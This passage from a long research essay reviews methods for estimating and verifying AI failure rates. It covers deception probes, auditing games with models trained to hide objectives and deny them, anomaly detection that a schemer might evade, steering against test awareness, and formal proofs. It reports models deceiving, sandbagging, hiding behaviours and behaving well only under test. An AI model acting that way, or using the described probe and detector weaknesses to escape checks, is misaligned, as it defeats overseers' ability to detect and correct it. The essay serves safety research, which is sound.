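The theorem uses losses on test inputs, where medicines come up once in 10,000 conversations. About six of the 61,658 test inputs would concern medicines, and they would be among the roughly 6,200 that the probe flags. But the proof applies Hoeffding's inequality as though every input belonged to each group.

The estimate of u still holds, and it is useful when the company already suspects a trigger. The company can write its own medicine questions and measure the assistant's failure rate on them. If the assistant fails on 30% of them and the probe shows that such questions make up 10% of the website's traffic, they add about 3 percentage points to the overall failure rate, and nobody has to label the pharmacy's conversations. This assumes that the company's questions are as hard as the customers'. It also doesn't help with a trigger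 nobody has thought of, because there would be no examples to train the probe on.

### Where the probe's accuracy comes from

The formula treats the probe's error rates as known, but in practice they are estimates from labelled examples. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, make this criticism of COVID-19 surveys and add that the corrected estimate is often negative. In the pharmacy example, measuring the false-positive rate on 100 harmless conversations would leave a margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. That alone makes u uncertain by 6.6 points, however many unlabelled conversations the company runs through the probe.

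Rare triggers make u much harder to estimate, because nearly all the flags are false alarms. If u is 0.01% and the company thinks the false-positive rate is 10% when it is really 10.5%, it will estimate u at about 0.6%, which is 60 times too high. Estimating a 10% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point takes about 13,800 labelled harmless conversations.

The same formula can correct the verdicts of a model used as a judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives confidence intervals that account for the limited number of labelled examples. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, resamples its labelled data for the same purpose. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that these intervals can widen sharply when J is small. It also considers a method that starts from the average of the human labels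 and uses the judge's verdicts only to reduce noise, so a poor judge harms the estimate less.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations from a commercial system in which the judge flagged nothing, so the correction had no flags to use. The bound for readers who miss some failures still applies, and is about 1.5% for 1,000 random conversations and a judge that catches 20% of failures.

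Error rates can also change with the inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A standard linear probe, which averages its score over the whole prompt, missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and flagged about 1% of ordinary ones, so J was 0.85. When attacks were placed in very long prompts full of code, the same probe missed 99.1% of them, and J fell to about 0.004. If a tenth of the long prompts were attacks, the formula with the short-prompt error rates would give an estimate of −0.6%.

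A redesigned probe that takes the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens missed only 3.0% of the long attacks, although its training prompts were all short. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The researchers could measure these error rates only because they had labelled examples of both kinds of attack.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends estimating the error rates on a random subsample of the material being monitored. This is the right remedy for the pharmacy too, but it requires labelling some of the website's conversations.

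### Probes for deception

Readers can see whether a text is about a subject such as medicines, so a probe for that subject mainly saves labour. A probe for deception could detect lies that a reader would miss, because an honest reply and a lie may use the same words. If such a probe worked, a company could ask its assistant about its goals and check whether the answer was honest, which would be evidence about the assistant's disposition.

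*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how far access to a model's internals reduces the need for labelled data. A system prompt told four open-weight models either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the models then judged whether statements were true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. With 3,000 labelled transcripts but no activations, its average AUROC was 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. With activations from one layer, it reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

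Access therefore improved detection more than a thirtyfold increase in data did, but only for lies of the kind in the training set. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind and 0.67 on others, such as falsely claiming ignorance to a user with harmful intentions. Adding transcripts usually made performance on these other kinds slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for other reasons.

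They found the opposite when the task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries helped much more than more access, because the outputs already contain the information needed. A company that only wants to know its assistant's average failure rate is in a similar position.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception in a small Llama model and tested it on three other datasets. The probe scored 0.87 when the model was asked to confirm a false account of insider trading, 0.71 on the report where the model first gave that account, and 0.61 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect deception in those datasets.

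The original probe had learned the wrong pattern. Restricting it to about 15 well-chosen directions in the activations raised its score on the insider-trading report to 0.93, but choosing them required labelled examples from the new dataset. When a language model instead chose the directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the probe scored 0.88 on the report but only 0.66 on sandbagging.

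The prompts in these experiments told or encouraged the models to deceive, but developers worry more about deception that a model learns in training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from AISI, fine-tuned 13 models to hide something. One type of model, for example, assumed that the user was a woman and chose French word endings accordingly, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

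Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest replies. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1)/2, so we can use it to calculate J, and then use J to calculate how many unlabelled replies a company would need to estimate the share of lies to within 5 percentage points.

| Detector | J, prompted lies | Replies needed | J, trained lies | Replies needed |
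|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier deception probe | 0.70 | 1,500 | 0.04 | 461,000 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.62 | 1,900 | 0.30 | 8,200 |

Even 461,000 replies would not be enough in practice for the earlier probe, because with J = 0.04, an error of one percentage point in the probe's false-positive rate can shift the estimate by up to 25 percentage points.

Part of the problem was the threshold at which a probe raises an alarm. The researchers set it so that 1% of ordinary replies would trigger an alarm. The earlier probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so a different threshold would have given better results, but finding it takes labelled examples of trained lies. The original 2025 work on this probe reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies, but Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold from scores for single tokens instead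 of whole replies. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

### Who labels the lies

Labelling a reply as a lie makes a claim about what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can label confidently enough to evaluate a detector. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to mislead her, just as an opossum that plays dead is probably not thinking about what its predator believes. A model told to play a deceptive character may be following instructions in a story. Some prompts may also change what the model believes, so that its false statement is sincere.

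Mistaken labels occur in practice. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the labels on a set of transcripts in which Llama 3.3 seemed to give wrong answers on purpose to avoid helping with something harmful. Its judgements differed from the labels for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the replies labelled honest. Goyal and colleagues' Llama probe scored 0.49 on the same set, about the same as guessing. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would still score about 0.77, so bad labels probably don't explain the whole failure.

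For their own models, Cooney and colleagues kept only replies in which the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning. They also checked that the belief affected new tasks. The better of their two base models used the assumed gender in 78% of held-out cases where it was relevant. These checks provide better evidence than most earlier work had, but the filtering favours detectors that read the reasoning. A model that did so scored 0.82 in balanced accuracy, partly because the researchers had excluded lies that left no trace in the reasoning.

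Testing deception probes on labelled lies involves a circularity that seems hard to escape. To prove that a model is lying, a researcher needs a method that reveals what the model believes, so every labelled lie is one that some method can already detect. A probe's sensitivity on these lies may overstate its sensitivity on the lies that matter most, which no existing method can detect. I think current deception probes therefore can't certify that a model has a good disposition, although they could still help to decide which conversations a person should read.

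### Auditing games

An auditing game tests a whole investigation instead of a single detector. One team trains a model with a hidden objective, and other teams try to find that objective. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit the biases of reward models (programs that score replies during training) and to deny doing so. Goyal and colleagues recount that a team with the weights and training data discovered the objective, while a team that could only send the model messages did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the weights alone contributed.

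*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a benchmark with 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and has been trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigates by questioning the model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then lists ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeds if any guess is right.

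The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised success to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool in which another model writes many varied openings and the target model continues them as plain text. White-box tools helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. For these models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. White-box tools made little difference for models trained on example conversations, and one that pushed the activations towards honesty reduced overall success to 22.3%.

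Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misread, so a better investigator might learn more from the models' internals. The tools also benefited from known answers, because the researchers tuned them on 12 of the models, covering six of the behaviours.

To certify a model, we also need to know what it means when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its assistant has a hidden behaviour like those in the benchmark, and the audit would find such a behaviour 58% of the time if it existed. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 4.5%. This assumes that the company can recognise every wrong guess. The agent always lists ten guesses, even for a harmless model, so someone has to test each of them.

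Asking the model to confirm a guess is unreliable. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama 3.3, the model on which AuditBench is based, 22 questions, and it falsely confessed on four, including to having a hidden objective. They also question whether many of the models in auditing games know what they are hiding. In a later game about sandbagging, the designers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". An auditor could fail to find deception in such a model because there is none, even though the harmful behaviour is real.

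### Comparing an output with trusted ones

Probes and audits look for a fault that somebody has described or planted. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to work without a description of the fault. It starts from a trusted set of examples on which the model behaves normally, then checks whether a new output comes from the same internal process. The company could use its 1,000 clean conversations as the trusted set and flag any reply that the assistant seems to produce by a different process, even if the reply looks fine.

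*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions to compare the processes behind a model's outputs. These functions estimate how a small change in the importance of one training example would affect the model's output on another. A simple model might have one weight that affects ordinary conversations and another that affects only conversations about medicines. If the trusted conversations are all ordinary, changing the importance of one adjusts the first weight and doesn't change replies about medicines. The detector flags a reply about medicines because the trusted set has no influence on it. In a real network, most weights affect most outputs, so the detector needs a threshold for how little influence is suspicious.

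In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on language models with planted quirks. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They concluded that the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings, but needs better detectors and tests before anyone relies on it in high-stakes ones.

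The trusted set is itself a finite set of labelled examples, so it can have gaps. If it contains no conversations about medicines, even a good answer about them may come from an unfamiliar process, and the detector would raise a false alarm. Adding medicine conversations fixes this only if the labels are right. If the readers accept one dangerous answer by mistake, the detector will treat the process behind it as normal. A schemer might also use the same process in the trusted set as it does later, so there would be no anomaly to find.

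A company could reasonably send a conversation that triggers an alarm to a person for review, since a false alarm wastes only some reading time. A lack of alarms is much weaker evidence. To bound the failure rate from it, the company would need to know how sensitive the detector is to faults nobody has seen, and the planted quirks give only a rough idea of that.

### Steering a model away from test awareness

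Testers can also steer a model by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its activations while it runs. This could make the model behave as though it were not being tested. Heidari and colleagues built such a pattern by comparing activations on prompts from three benchmarks, including a set of maths problems, with activations on natural conversations. Adding a multiple of the pattern should increase evaluation awareness, and subtracting one should reduce it.

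*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used this kind of steering to check its test. In a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama, suppressing evaluation awareness left the self-preservation score almost unchanged. Increasing awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of replies with words that suggest awareness from 0.8% to 5.2%.

These results suggest that awareness would have made the model look safer but had little effect on the original test. They could also mean that the suppression didn't work. The change in the opposite direction is some evidence that the pattern is connected to awareness, though a pattern that only made the model more cautious could also lower the score. The count of telltale words is a poor check on suppression because it was already close to zero.

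The pattern has the same weakness as a deception probe. It comes from a finite set of prompts labelled as tests or natural conversations, and the two groups also differ in subject and style. If the pattern mostly represents "this is a maths problem", removing it may leave the model just as able to recognise that a simulated company with a suspiciously convenient opportunity for sabotage is a test. The tester would need to show that the pattern works on that kind of test, which requires cases where they know whether the model was aware of being tested.

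A model might also detect the steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when someone was altering their activations. The best one detected steering 95.5% of the time for concepts left out of the training, with no false alarms on unaltered runs. Because the models were trained for this task, the result doesn't show that ordinary models detect steering. The trained models were also easier to steer on a set of factual questions, so detecting the change did not help them resist it.

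If a steered model misbehaves more, the company has reason to distrust its original test. The company learns less if the model behaves equally well, because steering can change things other than awareness and customers will use the assistant without steering.

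## Proofs and estimates computed from the weights

A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another has 2^128 possible inputs. A million copies of the circuit, each testing a billion inputs a second, would take about 10^16 years to try them all. Engineers can still prove such a circuit correct because they know how its parts work together.

Suppose the circuit does long division in binary. At each of 64 steps, it brings down the next digit of the dividend. If the result is at least as large as the divisor, the circuit subtracts the divisor and writes a 1. Otherwise it writes a 0. An engineer can show that each step keeps the quotient and remainder correct for the digits so far, so they are correct after the last step. A chain of identical parts does the subtraction. Each part takes three bits, so eight tests check one part completely.

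Real designs are more complicated than this, and mistakes get through. In 1994, a flaw in the division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor led to a recall that cost the company about $475 million. Intel then turned to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification.

A neural network also has parts, and its weights determine exactly what each part computes. But training gives none of them a stated job, so nobody has a specification for each part or a rule for combining them. Researchers have to recover both through mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithm the weights implement. Unlike a probe, which reads activations on inputs that have been run, reasoning from the weights can cover inputs that nobody ever runs.

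### Proving the accuracy of small transformers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. There are only 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy. The average across the models was 99.92%.

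A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy with less computation. It combines a calculation on one model's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any model of that design, the calculation never returns more than the model's true accuracy.

Understanding how the models work reduced the computation needed for the proofs. The attention head gives larger numbers more attention, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4. If the input is 50, 40, 20, 30, the 50 gets over 200,000 times as much attention as the 40. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, so the model outputs 50.

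One of the proofs relies on attention adding up one term for each position in the input. For the input 50, 40, 20, 30, whether a wrong answer scores higher than the right answer, 50, depends on this sum. The sum with 40 and 20 in the middle is the average of the sum with two 40s there and the sum with two 20s. So if the model is right about both 50, 40, 40, 30 and 50, 20, 20, 30, it must also be right about 50, 40, 20, 30. The order of the numbers has a small effect, and the proof assumes the worst order. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

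| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the mechanism to avoid checking all these inputs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared variables | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs that take the least compute find the worst case for each part of the model separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. The parts are 10 and 0 for one value of that number, and 0 and 10 for the other. The sum is always 10, but adding the two separate minimums gives 0. For each value of the shared number, the correction in the third row moves the average of the second part into the first part. In this example, the separate minimums then add up to 10.

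A guarantee of 70.2% does not cover the other 29.8% of inputs, though the model may still be correct on them. If only average accuracy mattered, sampling would have been much simpler, though it carries a small risk of an unlucky sample, which a proof does not. The inputs that make up the 95.3% can also be identified, and the model is certain to be correct on each of them.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extended the method to networks that learn operations such as combining two rotations of a shape. The verifier starts from an idealised network that follows the researchers' explanation exactly, and calculates the margin between the right answer and the others. It then bounds how much the real network's outputs can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right. This gave useful guarantees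 for a majority of the trained models. For one of them, the paper's own explanation led to a guarantee of 100% accuracy, while a rival explanation led to a guarantee of 0%. The rival explanation may still be correct about the parts it covers, but it left too much of the network unexplained to support a short proof.

### Errors that build up

Gross and colleagues identify unexplained noise as the main obstacle to proofs for larger models. In their transformers, the matrix that controls attention has one component about 620 times as large as the next, so ignoring the rest barely changes the model. But this matrix is the product of several others. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of those separately, they had to allow for all the small errors reinforcing one another. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.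 They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't reinforce one another.

Each of these proofs also needed a person to write it for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a more general procedure. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activations at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof works through the model in order, and at each layer

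error ≤ K × error at the previous layer + new error

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 10 and each layer added an error of 0.01, the bound would be 0.01 after one layer and 11.11 after four. The paper applied the procedure to a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It got meaningful bounds within single layers of one type, but none for the model as a whole.

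Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps, then deleted all but the largest feature at each neuron. The penalized crosscoder kept 63% of its ability to stand in for the original layer, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Descriptions with less overlap might therefore make proofs easier, although a heavier penalty also made the crosscoder describe the model less accurately.

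### Estimating rare outputs

If 100 errors are each of size 1, they could add up to 100, but if their signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 10. A proof has to allow for a total of 100. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, presumes that quantities are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so it would use 10. Its methods therefore produce estimates, which can be wrong, rather than proofs.

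*Competing with sampling* describes ARC's goal of far outperforming random sampling at estimating how often a model's outputs would be catastrophic. If a trigger occurs in one test input in a billion, a tester needs about 3 billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Someone who understood the weights might be able to estimate the trigger's probability without finding an example.

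Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate as 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random.

Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The inputs were eight kinds of random token strings, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words. For each kind, they chose 256 tokens that a model hardly ever predicts and estimated how often it would predict each one. The true probabilities, which they measured on 4.3 billion inputs, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so even the most common of these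 tokens would turn up less than once on average.

Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the token more likely, samples those more often, and reweights the results to correct for the oversampling, as in the example of the office and the clinic. The main alternative splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, so every first part can be paired with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If one input in 10,000 has an extreme first part and the same fraction has an extreme second part, the estimate is that one in 100 million has both, even if no input in the sample did.

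Both approaches beat direct sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate. However, this ranking depends on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton used

loss = R − ln R − 1, where R = true probability ÷ estimate

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because many methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

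In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that a tester would not have the true probabilities in practice. They compared the methods again on the same benchmark, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned zero. The method that assumes independence avoided this problem but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

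Parulekar and Liu's own method moves towards the rare event in stages, like the black-box method of Eshra and colleagues, but searches through activations instead of prompts. It did best on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. Its estimates still aren't upper bounds, so a developer can't rule out that they are too low.

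Wu and Hilton also suggest a way to catch a model that behaves well only in tests. The tester would define a distribution so broad that every input that occurs in real use has at least a small probability, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. In Srivastava's terms, this makes t tiny but not zero. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not cause one by accident. Wu and Hilton's experiments are a long way from this. Each concerned a single token, which a developer could block, whereas real harm usually takes a long reply or a series of actions.

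### Networks with random weights

ARC's more recent results are for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which repeatedly multiply a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and apply a simple function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) take an MLP with random weights and estimate its average output over random inputs without running it.

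If a single number follows a standard bell curve and the network replaces negative values with zero, the average result is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. In a wide network, each input to a layer is a sum of many terms, so it nearly follows a bell curve and a similar formula applies. The method also tracks how the inputs vary together and how far they depart from a bell curve.

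In networks with 256 numbers per layer and two hidden layers, sampling needed about 1,000 times as much computation to reach the same mean squared error. With four hidden layers it needed 10 to 100 times as much, but with eight, sampling did better than the most detailed versions of the new method. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth and a suitably small error, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. (The proof covers a slightly different kind of MLP from the one in the main experiments.)

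The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it had an error under 30% for probabilities of around 1 in 570,000. It remained better than every alternative tested until the probability fell to nearly 1 in 57 million. With the same amount of computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability is below 1 in 5,695.

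These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has made little effort to optimise it for real hardware. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, which ARC set up to encourage improvements. The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

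A network with random weights does nothing useful, so the main question is whether the method can work on trained networks. Training creates specific relationships between activations, and an estimate that ignores them could be badly wrong. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are part of the base case, because training starts from random weights. The inductive step would update the estimate after each step of training, using extra information about which relationships have become important. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

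The plan relies on a conjecture that ARC calls the matching sampling principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives one version, which holds that for any network design, some method that reasons from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extend the conjecture to trained networks, if the method also receives their training history. They acknowledge that this extension is bold. It implies, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

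If the plan works, developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a disaster that never occurs in the training data. ARC argues that good estimates for the most advanced models should reveal a deceptive model during training, even if it behaves well on every training input. So far, ARC has used this method only to train a tiny network to imitate another tiny network, and ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

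### Verification in the worst case

Arvan objects that research on a model's internals also relies on a finite sample. This applies to activations, which researchers record on particular inputs, but not to the weights, because a tester can have all of them. It is still difficult to work out what the weights imply for the model's behaviour.

The first part of the computational barrier in Agarwal's paper applies to networks that replace negative values with zero. Deciding whether such a network meets a simple requirement on every input in some range is NP-hard, because a network can encode a logic puzzle so that its output crosses a threshold only if the input solves the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

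The second part uses Rice's theorem, which applies to Turing-complete systems, those that can carry out any computation if they have unlimited memory. No procedure can correctly decide, for every program in such a system, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision, so they are not strictly Turing-complete. Only the NP-hardness result applies to these models.

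Both results show that no method works well on every network, but they leave open how hard any particular network is. Gross and colleagues needed only 34 million operations to prove that their transformers are right on 95.3% of inputs. The NP-hardness result is about correct behaviour on every input, so a tester can still estimate an average failure rate by sampling. Agarwal's definition of alignment tolerates a small share of failures, but the proof uses a requirement that allows none.

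Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons, whose output had to be at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The verifier used interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each neuron could take. These bounds can be loose because they ignore relationships between neurons. For instance, if x is between 0 and 1, the computed range for x − x is −1 to 1. The verifier certified regions covering up to 49% of the square, but for the whole square it could guarantee only an output of at least 0.0002.

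This mainly shows how loose interval bounds are, though Agarwal treats it as confirmation of the impossibility theorems. The 32 neurons divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear within each piece, so its lowest value there is at a corner. A computer could check all the corners almost instantly. The requirement may also be false somewhere in the square, since the network was only 95% accurate on a grid of test points. If so, the verifier was correct not to certify it.

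Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can also plant some behaviours that nobody can find efficiently, even with full access to the weights.

### Writing the specification

The proofs about small transformers were possible partly because "the largest of four numbers" has an exact definition, unlike most of what people want from an AI system. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a three-part framework for systems that act in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

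Some researchers argue that testing is not enough for safety-critical systems, and cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for having a theory but a weaker one for formal guarantees, because engineers also rely on measured loads, inspections and generous safety margins.

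Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally. They suggest defining harm separately for each setting, or using several specifications at once, possibly with a probability for each. Critics of formal approaches reply that mathematics can't determine which specification is right. A complete account of what a model computes doesn't settle which effects on other people count, over what period, or what the model has permission to do. Agarwal adds that a verified specification is useful only if it represents what alignment requires.

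A specification can fail to cover some dangerous replies. For the pharmacy's assistant, the company might list every known dangerous pair of medicines and require that no reply recommend both medicines in a pair. A verifier could then prove that the assistant never recommends a listed pair by name. The assistant could still tell a customer to take a medicine with "your usual blood thinner", or recommend a pair not yet known to be dangerous.

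The company could instead let another model define what is unacceptable. Wu and Hilton suggest, for example, that "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. This definition is exact enough for a proof or an estimate, but the result would be about GPT-4's verdicts, including its mistakes. ARC's plan likewise depends on whatever program decides that an output is catastrophic.

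A world model can also become outdated. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a driverless car's test record might stop being a good guide if people began to drive more aggressively around such cars. A proof would have the same problem if its world model assumed that people's driving would not change.
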